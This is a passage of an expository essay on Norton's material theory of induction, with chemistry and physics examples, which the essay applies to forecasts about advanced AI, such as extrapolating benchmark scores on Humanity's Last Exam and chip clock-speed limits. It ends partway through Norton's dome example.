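# The Material Theory of Induction and Predictions About Advanced AI

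## What the material theory of induction says

The material theory of induction is a philosophical account of how evidence can support a conclusion that it doesn't guarantee. Inferences to such conclusions are called inductive. John D. Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed the theory in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) and has since defended it in two books. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the stock example of inferring that a piece of bread will nourish people because similar-looking bread has done so in the past. According to the material theory, facts about bread and digestion make this inference good. The theory denies that good inductive inferences share a common form, which most philosophers have tried to find.

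Any prediction about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is an inductive inference. Nobody has observed such a system, so nobody can measure a few of them and generalize. Predictions about when these systems will arrive or how they will behave therefore need some other justification.

Lack of observation alone doesn't make a prediction weak. In the nineteenth century, astronomers worked out where Neptune must be from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, before anyone knew Neptune existed. They relied on Newton's theory of gravitation, since they had no sample of similar cases to generalize from. Norton attributes the strength of their inference entirely to that theory, and not to the inference's form.

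### Bismuth and wax

Norton begins with two inferences that have exactly the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists routinely rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, and their textbooks give melting points for elements from a few samples. But the inference about wax is unreliable, since beeswax melts below 70°C.

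The English philosopher John Stuart Mill noticed in the nineteenth century that a single instance sometimes settles a general claim, while in other cases thousands of instances settle almost nothing. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton quotes Mill's remark that whoever could explain why would know more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients.

Norton's explanation is chemical. Samples of bismuth may differ in shape or location, but they all share the elemental nature that fixes their melting point. "Wax" is a name for various different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, and this fact licenses the step from some bismuth to all bismuth. No corresponding fact licenses the step from some wax to all wax. Norton calls such a fact the "material postulate" of the induction; a plainer name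 is "licensing fact". The fact's domain is the range of cases in which it holds.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions such as sulfur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. The conclusion about bismuth is therefore very likely but not certain. The inductive risk is the remaining chance that the conclusion is false even though the premises are true.

Marie Curie's work on radium shows how a licensing fact can justify generalizing from one small sample. She isolated about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, examined its crystals, and announced what form radium chloride crystals take in general. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, points out how selective she was. Her whole sample was also in Paris and at roughly room temperature, and she generalized neither of those facts. She was entitled to generalize the crystal form because of Haüy's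 principle, which crystallographers had already worked hard to establish: each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic crystal form. The principle has no bearing on location, so she was right not to generalize that.

### Why a rule cannot be both universal and successful

The material theory's rivals are formal theories of induction, which hold that inductive inferences are good because they fit a universal template. The oldest template is "some A are B, so all A are B". Norton also counts Bayesian methods, which apply the probability calculus to degrees of belief, as formal theories, but he addresses them in a separate, longer argument.

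Formal theorists modeled induction on deduction. If all men are mortal, then some men are mortal, and the same inference works for any A and B because the meanings of "all" and "some" make it valid. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton reverses this inference to show why the approach fails for induction. "Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" looks fine, but most other substitutions give bad inferences, such as "Some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks."

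A defender can try to repair the template by adding a condition, for instance that the A's must form a uniform group, but then has to say what "uniform" means. If the definition mentions elements and mixtures, the rule becomes a bit of chemistry and no longer covers every subject. Without any such particulars, "uniform" ends up meaning "of the sort for which the template works", which is circular. Norton finds throughout the literature on induction that a rule picks out the good inferences only if it relies on local facts, which keep it from applying everywhere. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows the same weakness. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does, so every green emerald examined to date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

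The failure of several templates doesn't prove that all must fail. Norton (2021) admits in *What Powers Inductive Inference?* that he can only work through a representative sample of formal theories, so he adds a general argument in two steps.

The conclusion of an inductive inference excludes some possibilities that its premises leave open. Otherwise the inference would be a deduction. So for any kind of inductive inference, there are conceivable worlds in which it regularly goes wrong, and anyone who uses it makes the factual assumption that the actual world isn't one of them. Norton argues that a universal rule used alongside such facts would itself have to add something to the premises, so there would also be worlds in which the rule goes wrong, and a further fact would have to justify its use.

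His example is the weather. Winters in some place have always been snowy, so next winter will be snowy. Where the climate is stable, that's a good inference. Where the climate is warming, it isn't. The example also separates two ways of being wrong. A freak mild winter in a stable climate means that the forecaster took a reasonable bet and lost it. A mild winter in a warming climate means that the bet was a poor one from the start. The bare ground looks the same in both cases, and so a missed forecast, about winters or about AI, doesn't by itself convict the reasoning behind it. (Nor does a lucky hit acquit it.)

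### What comes after 1, 3, 5, 7

The same point applies to series of measurements, which make up much of the evidence about AI. Suppose a series begins 1, 3, 5, 7. The next term is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2645. The four numbers alone give no reason to prefer one continuation over another.

Galileo met this series in the motion of falling bodies, which cover distances in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7 in successive equal intervals of time. He also knew that the ratios were the same whatever unit of time he chose. If the unit is doubled, for example, the new distances are 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5.

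Very few laws of fall have this property. Norton reports a proof that the distance covered in the *t*-th interval must be proportional to

*t*^*p* − (*t* − 1)^*p*

for some positive number *p*. A single ratio then fixes *p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2^*p* − 1 = 3, which gives *p* = 2, and the formula becomes 2*t* − 1, the odd numbers, for as long as the fall continues under the same law. Galileo lacked the mathematics to prove this in general, though a little arithmetic would have shown him that the simple alternatives fail. With the fact about units in hand, two measurements settle the whole series. Without it, four do not, and forty would not either.

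Mill had made a related remark about mathematicians who fill in the later terms of a series without calculating them. He thought they do this only when they have reason to believe that the later terms arise in the same way as the earlier ones, and that others who did so without such a reason had sometimes got false results.

### The uniformity of nature

If facts license inductions, a single very general fact might license them all. Mill thought the uniformity principle, the claim that the course of nature is uniform, was such a fact.

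Norton raises the same dilemma here. Taken literally, the principle is false, because the world differs from place to place and from time to time in nearly every respect. A charitable reading says only that nature is uniform in some respects, and a reasoner then needs to know which. Mill conceded this when he wrote that what is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". Filling in the description means listing particular laws and regularities, each with its own domain, and these then replace the general principle. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded in 1953 that every version of the principle is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful".

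Bertrand Russell knew that a run of past cases can mislead. His example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. In 1948 he rested scientific knowledge on five postulates, which, as *Russell and Logical Empiricism* (2020) notes, experience cannot justify. One of them requires causal processes to be continuous in space and time, which rules out action at a distance. This postulate is specific enough to be of some use, but Norton observes that if all induction depends on it, induction would be impossible in any universe where things do act at a distance. That is a strange implication for a theory of evidence.

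Norton allows that all the local licensing facts could be joined into a single enormous fact that would license every good induction. But to use it, a reasoner would have to find the part that concerns the case at hand and ignore the rest, so the induction would still depend on local facts, as the material theory holds. This is why Norton's slogan is "All induction is local."

The argument that no universal fact licenses all inductions is weaker than the argument that inductions need facts at all. It relies on the failure of a long search for such a fact, which is itself only inductive evidence. The dilemma about uniformity is a reason to expect the search to keep failing, but it does not quite prove that it must. This matters little for predictions about AI, because even someone who believes in a universal rule of induction will need particular facts about chips, programs or markets to get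 from the rule to a forecast.

### Hume's problem

The most famous objection to induction comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry, and matters of fact. Thought alone can establish relations of ideas, but it cannot establish that the future will resemble the past, since anyone can imagine that it won't. Appealing to experience is circular, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes this resemblance.

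Twentieth-century philosophers recast this as a problem about rules. A deductive proof that an inductive rule works would turn the rule into a deductive one. An inductive argument for the rule would have to use that same rule or another rule that needs its own justification, and so on without end.

Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, claims that on his theory the problem "can no longer be set up". The problem depends on there being universal rules of induction, and he denies that there are any. A fact about elements justifies the inference about bismuth, and more chemistry justifies belief in that fact. Critics reply that the regress comes back as a regress of facts. This dispute matters most when someone tries to check a fact that licenses an inference.

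### Facts that the reasoner may not know

A fact licenses an inference whether or not the reasoner knows it. Norton compares this with deduction, where a person can reason validly without ever having heard of logic. A metalworker before modern chemistry who generalized from a few lumps of bismuth inferred well, although nobody at the time could have explained what an element is. But someone who generalizes from a few samples of wax infers badly, even if they sincerely believe that wax is an element. When two people disagree about the background facts and reach incompatible conclusions, at most one of them has inferred well, and which one depends on what the facts are, not on how confident either person is.

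So a forecaster with good instincts and no theory might be making good inferences about AI. But other people have to decide whether to rely on the forecast, and they can't check a fact that nobody has stated. In practice, as Norton grants, people go by their best judgment of what the facts are, and that judgment can be mistaken. Naming the fact gives them a better question to investigate. A chemist can investigate whether samples of an element share a melting point, whereas the question of whether extrapolation is reliable in general is close to unanswerable. Norton describes this as moving the inductive risk out of the template and into a fact, where people can assess it and sometimes reduce it.

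### Where licensing facts about AI might come from

Norton built his theory on cases from chemistry, physics and astronomy. No published work appears to apply it to AI forecasting at length, so applying it to AI is an extension he hasn't endorsed.

Most current AI systems are models, large collections of adjustable numbers that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training is the process that sets those numbers. The computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its prediction, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

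Loss measures error, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over many pieces. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one tenth gives about 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero.

Models trained with more compute have had lower loss so far, so one might predict that the next, larger model will too. This inference has the same form as the ones about bismuth and wax, so its form can't be used to judge whether it is sound. "Language model" could be a word like "wax", a single name for systems that differ in design, data and training method. Or some fact about training could make these systems alike in the respect that matters, as samples of an element are alike in how they melt. Counting past models won't show which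 is true without some knowledge of why their loss fell. Loss also measures only prediction error, so predicting whether a future system could run a laboratory requires a further fact that connects loss with that ability.

Predictions of failure need a license just as much. Before modern chemistry, people had failed to turn lead into gold and had failed to make organic matter out of inorganic matter, and the two records of failure looked alike. Norton recounts that chemists later learned that no chemical method could make gold from lead, but that organic matter could be made once someone found the right method. A list of things that AI has never done could contain both kinds of failure.

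Facts relevant to such questions might come from four domains. Physics covers the energy, heat and signal speeds that limit how many operations a machine can perform. The theory of computation covers what any program can do and in how many steps. Facts about training concern how loss changes with compute and data, and which behavior the process rewards. Economics covers who pays for the chips and electricity, and what they hope to earn from them.

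These domains differ in reach. A physical limit holds for every machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet, but it may be so far above what present hardware can do that it rules out very little. A regularity in training can support a much more precise prediction, but only about systems trained in the same way, and advanced AI may not be trained that way.

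## Writing out a prediction and naming the fact that would license it

The prediction that AI will keep getting better at science is too loose for any fact to license. It leaves open which systems will improve, by what measure and until when, so nobody can tell whether to look for the license in physics, in training or in economics. A forecaster who wants to apply the material theory can proceed in this order:

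1. Write down the evidence and the conclusion, with the variables, the scope and a date.
2. Find an inference of the same form that fails.
3. Name the fact that separates the good inference from the bad one.
4. State that fact's domain.
5. Say what would show the fact to be false.
6. Record the risk that remains even if the fact is true.

In the bismuth example, wax supplies step 2, and the general uniformity of chemical elements supplies steps 3 and 4. The claim of uniformity would be false if most elements behaved like sulfur. The remaining risk is that bismuth is one of the few that do.

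The list adapts Norton's theory, and he hasn't proposed it himself. In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) tells Paul Bartha, a philosopher who writes on analogy, that he is concerned only with what makes an inference good, and he leaves to others the more ambitious question of how scientists find good ones. Searching for a counterpart that fails is therefore only a heuristic. Two inferences usually differ in many ways, and it's easy to pick a difference that doesn't matter. In *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, Norton (2014) grants in a later note that a reasoner may have to guess at the licensing fact, and can't be sure of the inference until further investigation confirms the guess.

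### Choosing what to generalize

Whether the evidence supports a conclusion depends on how the forecaster words it. Suppose a chemist sees that a grain of common salt is a perfect cube. She can't conclude that all salt crystals are cubes, because salt that crystallizes in the presence of urea can form octahedra. She could safely conclude that all salt forms crystals, but that is too weak to be of much use. She can conclude that all salt crystals belong to the cubic system, which means they have three perpendicular axes of equal length, as both cubes and octahedra do. Crystallographers worked for about a century to find descriptions like this one, and Norton thinks finding them was the most important part of the inductive work.

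Marie Curie had these descriptions when she generalized from her speck of radium chloride. She carried out several thousand crystallizations to separate it from barium chloride, which is chemically nearly the same. Her thesis has only a few sentences on the crystals' form, and in them she reports that the two chlorides look exactly alike.

Norton admires the choice to state the claim as a comparison between radium chloride and barium chloride. The main danger in generalizing from one sample was polymorphism, where a single substance crystallizes in more than one system. If radium chloride did this, barium chloride would probably do it too, and the claim that the two match would still hold. Saying outright that all radium chloride is monoclinic, like barium chloride, would have been riskier on the same evidence.

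Norton also narrowed the scope of Curie's conclusion. He first wrote it as a claim about all samples, but after criticism from Pat Corvini he limited it to samples "prepared under comparable conditions". He admitted that this phrase covers many conditions, including the temperature of the solution, how fast it evaporates, the walls of the vessel and any impurities. A score on an AI test also depends on the conditions under which it was obtained.

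### What "the simplest curve" takes for granted

Many forecasts about AI start from points on a graph. If a straight line and a quadratic curve fit the points about equally well, most people extend the straight line because it is simpler. Norton argues that this preference is justified only if certain facts hold, and people rarely state those facts.

Curve fitting depends on each measurement being a true value plus some noise, because the aim is to remove the noise and recover the true curve. It also depends on using variables that suit the subject. A car's speed and the time it takes to cover a mile carry the same information, but a trend that is a straight line when plotted with one is a curve when plotted with the other.

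Norton shows how much this matters with simulated data. He generates points from the line *y* = *x*, for *x* between 0 and 0.9, and then replaces *x* with *z* = arcsin *x*, so the true relation becomes *y* = sin *z*. He fits a linear, a quadratic, a cubic and a quartic curve to the new points. All four fit the data closely but go wrong as soon as they extend beyond its range. Adding more terms doesn't fix this, because no polynomial with a finite number of terms equals the sine function.

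The family of curves has to suit the subject too. Suppose a signal gets weaker with distance *r*. If some medium absorbs it, its intensity is

*I*(*r*) = *I*(0) *e*^(−*λr*)

for some constant *λ*, and a graph of log *I* against *r* is a straight line. If the signal merely spreads out through space, then *I*(*r*) = *A*/*r*² for some constant *A*, and the straight line appears only on a graph of log *I* against log *r*. Over a short stretch the data could look straight on either graph. What decides between them is knowledge of how the signal loses strength. Astronomers rely on the same sort of knowledge when they fit a new comet's path with an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, because those are the paths that gravitation theory allows.

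A poor choice of curve does little harm between the data points, because almost any family of curves comes close enough to the truth there. But curves that agree closely within the range of the data can diverge quickly outside it. Nearly all predictions about advanced AI fall outside that range, including those based on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its compute, size or training data.

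### Moving the risk into a fact

On a formal theory, people can reduce inductive risk by collecting more evidence or by finding better rules of inference. Norton observes that outside statistics, scientists put little effort into the rules. He argues that they don't need to, because a new fact can serve as a premise and also license further inferences.

People noticed long ago that the tides follow the moon's movements, and guessed that the moon causes them. As long as this guess relied on a general rule about correlation and cause, its risk was hard to judge, because many correlations are misleading. Newton's theory of gravitation later implied that the moon must pull on the oceans, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can examine the evidence for the theory, much of which has nothing to do with tides. Norton calls this "converting schematic risk into presumptive risk".

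Replacing a shaky rule with a shaky fact doesn't reduce a forecaster's risk until someone investigates the fact. Norton imagines a chemist who sees that a few crystals of radium chloride resemble those of barium chloride, and who generalizes because salts take only a few crystalline forms. The strength of that inference depends on how many forms there are, which chemists can find out.

They also have to decide what would count against the fact, which can be difficult. René Just Haüy, whose principle licensed Curie's inference, found that the angles at which a mineral called heavy spar splits differed by three and a half degrees between samples from Sicily and Derbyshire. This threatened his whole theory. The Sicilian mineral then turned out to be barium sulfate and the Derbyshire one strontium sulfate, so "heavy spar", like "wax", had been a name for more than one substance.

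The rescue was fair because chemists could tell the two substances apart without looking at the angles. Otherwise anyone could save any principle by calling its exceptions something else. Similarly, a forecaster who drops a disappointing AI model from a trend because it "wasn't really a frontier model" needs a test for frontier models that doesn't depend on whether they fit the trend.

### When the fact and the evidence entail the conclusion

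In a limiting case, the licensing fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Philosophers call this demonstrative induction, and Norton's main example is Newton's argument for the inverse-square law of gravity.

If the sun attracts a planet with a force proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them, the planet will follow an ellipse that stays put. Astronomers saw orbits like this. But that doesn't prove the law, since some other force might produce the same orbits. Newton therefore worked out what would happen under any force proportional to 1/*r*^*n*. For nearly circular orbits and *n* below 3, the angle that a planet travels around the sun between its farthest and nearest points is

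180° / √(3 − *n*).

When *n* = 2, the angle is exactly 180°, and the planet comes closest to the sun at the same place on every orbit. When *n* = 2.1, the angle is about 190°, and the long axis of the orbit rotates by about 19° each time. The observed axes stay fixed, so *n* must be 2.

Once someone grants that the force varies as some power of the distance, this last step carries no inductive risk. Norton considers the step legitimate because the reasoner already took the risk by accepting the licensing fact.

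That earlier risk can still turn out badly. Haüy's principle was originally that each crystalline substance has exactly one characteristic form, so a single good sample entailed the form of all the others. But carbon occurs as both graphite and diamond, and calcium carbonate as both calcite and aragonite. The deductions were valid, but the principle they relied on was false. Chemists kept a weaker version with "generally" added, which supports a strong inference but not a proof.

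### A worked example: Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presented a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. The best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. About 22 months later, in November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the model's score on the test as 74.2% with tools.

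Suppose a forecaster reasons that the score rose by 66.2 points in 22 months, so it will rise by 66.2 points in the next 22. The score would then reach 140.4% in September 2028. The models went from about 200 right answers to 1,855, a gain of 1,655, and there are only 645 questions left to get right.

A forecaster working when the best score was 40% could have made an inference of the same form. The score had risen 32 points from 8%, so she would have expected it to rise another 32 over an equal period, to 72%, which is a sensible number. What fact would have supported her inference but does not support one that starts from 74.2%?

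She needed the models to keep improving at this kind of question. She also needed the exam to contain plenty of questions just beyond the models of the day, so that each improvement would produce more right answers. This second requirement is a fact about the exam more than about AI, and it holds only over a range of scores. Near the top, few unanswered questions remain, and they aren't a fair sample of the exam, because the best model has already failed them. Some are probably much harder than the rest, and others may have wrong or disputed official answers (Phan and colleagues estimated how often experts disagree). Models could keep improving at their old pace while the score hardly moved, so a flat score near the top would be poor evidence that AI had stalled.

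This explanation is a conjecture, but people could check it by looking at which questions each new model gets right for the first time and how experts rate the ones that are left.

Extrapolation is also weak near the bottom of the range. The organizers tried each question on leading models before accepting it and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and reviewers chose the exam from these. The low scores were therefore "partially by design", and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

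The two headline scores don't measure quite the same thing, because o1 had no tools. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. That difference of 7.9 points is too small to explain a rise of 66, but it is nearly as large as the 8.6 points between Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on Anthropic's page. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, because scores on other tests had risen quickly from almost nothing to almost perfect. They didn't specify whether tools were allowed, which could determine whether they were right in a close case.

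Extrapolating in log-odds instead of percentages avoids the impossible 140%. If *p* is the fraction of right answers, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can rise without limit while *p* stays below 1. The log-odds rose by 3.50, from −2.44 to 1.06. The same rise again gives 4.56, or a score of 99%. That score is possible, but nothing so far licenses the prediction, because a straight line in log-odds needs a supporting fact just as a straight line in percentages does. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, for example, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%, and could reach 99% only by reproducing most of the mistakes.

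A more careful prediction, with numbers chosen for illustration, might be that the best published score with tools on all 2,500 questions will pass 85% by the end of 2027. The evidence is that score's recent rise from 65.6% to 74.2%. The licensing fact would be that at least 270 of the 645 questions Fable 5.2 missed have sound answers and are within reach of the next models. Its domain is this set of questions under similar test conditions. An expert review that found most of the 645 questions faulty would show that it is false.

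Even if the fact were true, the prediction could still fail, since companies could lose interest in the exam and stop publishing scores. The prediction could also come true only because answers leaked onto the web. The testers of Mythos Preview blocked known sources that discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had looked it up.

### Common errors

Some supposed licensing facts are too vague to license anything. "Technology tends to improve" is compatible with a score of 75% in 2028 and with one of 99%, so it gives no reason to expect either. Bartha objected that the facts behind an analogy are sometimes too vague to support an inference. Norton replied that in such cases the right conclusion is that the inference has no warrant.

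Another error is to restate the conclusion as the fact that supports it. Someone who says that scores will pass 85% because the trend will continue has only repeated the prediction. Technical language can hide this, as when philosophers limit a template to "uniform" groups but can explain "uniform" only by saying that the template works. A useful check is whether anyone could gather evidence for the fact without already knowing the conclusion. Chemists could learn from lead and tin that elements have stable melting points before they had melted any bismuth. Experts can likewise review the 645 questions before the next model attempts them.

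A forecaster can also go wrong by applying a true fact outside its domain. This mistake is easy to make with exam scores. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam, Humanity's Last Exam, would not by itself show that a model can do research, because research problems are open-ended and the exam's questions are not. Anthropic's comparison of its model Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives some support to this warning. Opus 5.5 scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam (67.7% to 57.2%), but GPT-6 Astra scores higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks (68.1% to 58.7%).

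## Checking the licensing fact, and the charge of endless regress

A forecaster who has named a licensing fact still has to find out whether it is true, and that usually takes more induction. Chemists haven't melted every sample of every element, so they infer from the samples they have tested that elements are generally uniform. That inference needs its own licensing fact. Critics think this starts a regress as damaging as the one Hume found. Norton thinks that following the regress just means learning science.

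Norton (2021), in a draft chapter also titled *The Problem of Induction*, traces the support for the claim, which almost nobody doubts, that no one will ever build a perpetual motion machine. The licensing fact is the conservation of energy. In the winter of 1862–63, when this law was still new, the German physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave a popular lecture on the grounds for it. He went through falling weights, water mills, crossbows, steam engines, burning fuel, batteries and electric motors. In every case, when one capacity for doing work disappeared, another took its place. Each item rested on earlier experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces.

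If someone had kept asking Helmholtz for reasons, his answers would have led back to work done in laboratories across Europe. The questions would have multiplied quickly, but each would have had an ordinary answer that another physicist could check.

### From a chip forecast to a measurement

Suppose someone forecasts that the chips used to train AI in 2030 will have clock speeds below 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles per second. The evidence is that clock speeds have risen little for two decades. Intel's processors ran at about 5 megahertz in 1978 and passed 3 gigahertz in 2002, but the fastest desktop chips now run at only around 6 gigahertz. The flat trend can't justify the forecast by itself, because a forecaster in 2002 who extended the previous 24 years of steep growth would have been wrong.

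The licensing fact concerns heat. A transistor that switches *f* times a second uses power of roughly

*P* = *CV*²*f*,

where *V* is the voltage and *C* measures how much charge it takes to reach that voltage. For decades engineers lowered *V* as they made transistors smaller, so they could raise *f* without melting the chip. They then found that they couldn't lower *V* much further.

The obstacle is leakage. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a certain threshold voltage. To keep it fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, and then more current leaks through when the switch is off. In an ordinary transistor, each tenfold cut in leakage takes at least

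(*kT*/*q*) ln 10

of extra threshold voltage. Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *q* is the charge of an electron, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 60 millivolts. Lowering the threshold of an ideal transistor by 120 millivolts therefore makes it leak a hundred times as much.

Engineers can check this on a single transistor by raising the voltage in small steps and recording the current. Other experiments support the values of the constants. Before *k* became a defined quantity in 2019, physicists had measured it to about one part in a million from the speed of sound in argon gas.

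No forecaster needs to follow the chain that far, because an error of one part in a million in *k* would make no difference to a forecast of clock speeds in 2030. The forecast is more likely to fail because the licensing fact itself holds only for ordinary transistors near room temperature. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, the limit falls from 60 millivolts to 15, and researchers have built experimental transistors that get below the limit by working differently. So the forecaster should find out whether anyone is likely to sell cooled or unconventional chips in large numbers by 2030. A reasonable rule, though Norton doesn't give it, is to stop following a chain when no plausible discovery further along it would change the forecast.

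The forecast covers only clock speed. Chips have continued to do more arithmetic per second because designers make them perform more operations in parallel, so a forecast of total performance would need further facts.

### Kelly's objection

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that chains like this one could never have started. His argument runs as follows:

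1. To learn something by induction, a person must already know the fact that licenses the inference.
2. Consider the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People knew only what they had observed, what follows from it by deduction, and whatever pure thought can establish.
3. The licensing fact for the first induction must come from this stock of knowledge.
4. Facts that can license inductions, such as the uniformity of the elements, go beyond observation, and people learn them by induction.
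5. So nobody could ever have made the first induction.

Kelly doesn't accept the skeptical conclusion. He assumes there is some true account of why people are justified in reasoning inductively, and argues that the material theory doesn't provide it. He doesn't think this refutes the theory, since many Bayesians admit they have no answer to Hume either.

Kelly has a related doubt about whether all induction is local. He trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about the two newspapers. A traditional philosopher can agree that such facts matter, but will say that a more general norm explains why a good record is a reason for trust. Kelly thinks the material theory hasn't ruled this out.

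In 2003 Norton suggested that the chains might end in "brute facts of experience." John Worrall, another philosopher of science, replied that such facts presumably concern single things, so somewhere in the chain a reasoner still has to leap to a general claim. Norton later called his 2003 treatment "too hasty."

### Borrowing a fact, and paying it back

Norton's revised answer builds on his point that a reasoner may have to guess at the licensing fact. Her hypothesis can be far more general than anything she has observed, but she still has to find evidence for it later. If she never finds any, she has to give up the inference.

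This removes the need to know a general fact before making the first inference, but it doesn't show how to support the hypothesis later. That support will also be inductive, so it will need licensing facts. Some of those will be hypotheses too, so a reasoner could end up supporting one unsupported hypothesis with another.

Norton accepts that chains of support sometimes lead back to where they started. He says Kelly's argument assumes that support works like a tower, with observations at the bottom and each layer resting on the one below. Norton instead compares support to an arch, whose stones hold one another up. The inverse-square law of gravity licenses astronomers to fit ellipses to the observed positions of Venus, and elliptical orbits are evidence for the inverse-square law. Similarly, Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² connects the conservation of energy with the conservation of mass,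 so chemists' evidence for one became evidence for the other.

Norton also uses the arch to answer Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn, who argue that each licensing fact needs a more general one to support it, until the series ends in a tight circle. He replies that they invented this series. In the chip example, a general claim about transistors gets some of its support from the speed of sound in one gas, which is not a more general fact about transistors.

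Norton considers a circle of facts better than a rule that justifies itself, because too many bad rules can pass their own tests. He borrows an example from Wesley Salmon, in which a crystal gazer uses his crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing works and concludes that it does. Norton holds that a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and that in science further evidence usually resolves both problems.

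His reply works well where people can measure the parts of a circle separately. For example, physics students sometimes use the current through a transistor to measure *k*/*q*, and engineers use *k*/*q* to predict the current through transistors. This circle would prove little if no one had measured *k* in any other way, but the argon experiments also measured *k*, and their value agreed when it could have differed.

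The reply is weaker for young sciences. Norton makes his claim about mature ones, and he grants that early in a science's development the justification may be only partial, because some hypotheses don't yet have support. He expects rival theories to compete until evidence favors one of them, since whatever strengthens one weakens the others. This may be right in the long run, but someone making a forecast for 2030 can't wait for that to happen. Physicists have had many decades to cross-check the physics of transistors, but there are few cross-checks on a claim about how training will shape systems far more capable than any yet built. A forecaster who relies on such a claim should say that it still lacks some of the support it needs.

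### Facts and knowledge of facts

Norton also objects to the first step of Kelly's argument, which is about what a person must know. Norton says his own theory is about which propositions support which others, whatever anyone believes. He sees no reason to think our ancestors were ever in the state Kelly describes, with plenty of observations and no general knowledge. Kelly is uneasy about this imaginary moment too, but he thinks Norton is committed to it. Norton wrote in 2003 that to learn a fact by induction "we must already know a fact."

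Patrick Skeels concludes in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that Norton wavers between two theories. In one, the fact itself licenses the inference, and in the other, knowledge of the fact does. Skeels argues that neither theory solves Hume's problem.

If the fact is enough, he says, a believer in universal rules can use the same solution. She can say that her rule is justified whenever the world suits it, even if nobody knows that it does. Norton is happy with this result, because someone who justifies her rules by facts has become a material theorist. That seems fair, although it makes his case depend on his separate argument that no single fact could license a rule for every subject.

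Skeels then asks how anyone can decide which inferences to make if the facts that justify them may be unknown, a problem he calls "Norton's Decision." If the facts must be known instead, he objects that mutual support may justify a set of beliefs but can't justify the use of a rule, since a rule can't cohere with beliefs. Norton answers that a proposition can also work as a rule. "If A then B" states something and also entitles anyone to infer B from A.

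Norton says that he has one theory, not two, and that it explains both which inductive inferences are good and how a person can know that a particular one is good. On his theory, an inference is good if a true fact licenses it, and a person can know that it is good by finding out that the fact is true. He admits that he put the point badly at least once, in a 2003 sentence that said a belief, rather than a fact, licenses an inference.

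This answers the charge that Norton holds two theories, but Skeels's question about decisions remains hard. Norton advises tracing the fact's support, which means doing more induction and relying on more facts. This can help a great deal if someone doubts only a particular claim about chips, but it won't help someone who doubts all induction.

The distinction matters for anyone who uses forecasts. Suppose an engineer in 2002 had watched chips get hotter and inferred that clock speeds would soon stop rising. Her inference may have been good even if she had never heard of the leakage limit. But to give her employer a reason to rely on the forecast, she needed evidence that the limit existed.

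A person can also have the right evidence without being justified in believing the conclusion. The philosopher Ruth Weintraub imagines someone who has seen bismuth melt at 271°C but justifiably believes that bismuth isn't an element. She finds it implausible that this person is justified in generalizing. Norton agrees, but attributes the problem to the person's other beliefs, since the premises still support the conclusion.

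### A regularity without a known reason

Kelly suspected that the material theory would have the most trouble with inductions that seem reasonable even though nobody knows a relevant fact. In 2015, the philosopher of science Richard Dawid proposed such a case, based on one of Norton's thought experiments.

Norton imagines a tiny mass resting on top of a perfectly smooth dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

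*h* = (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For this shape, Newton's laws say that the mass accelerates at a rate equal to √*r*. It can therefore stay at the top forever, where *r* = 0. But it can also sit still until any time *T* and then slide off, with *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144, and this satisfies the same equation. Nothing has to push it. Norton, in *Induction without Probabilities*, stresses that Newton's theory gives no probabilities for when the mass will move or in which direction.

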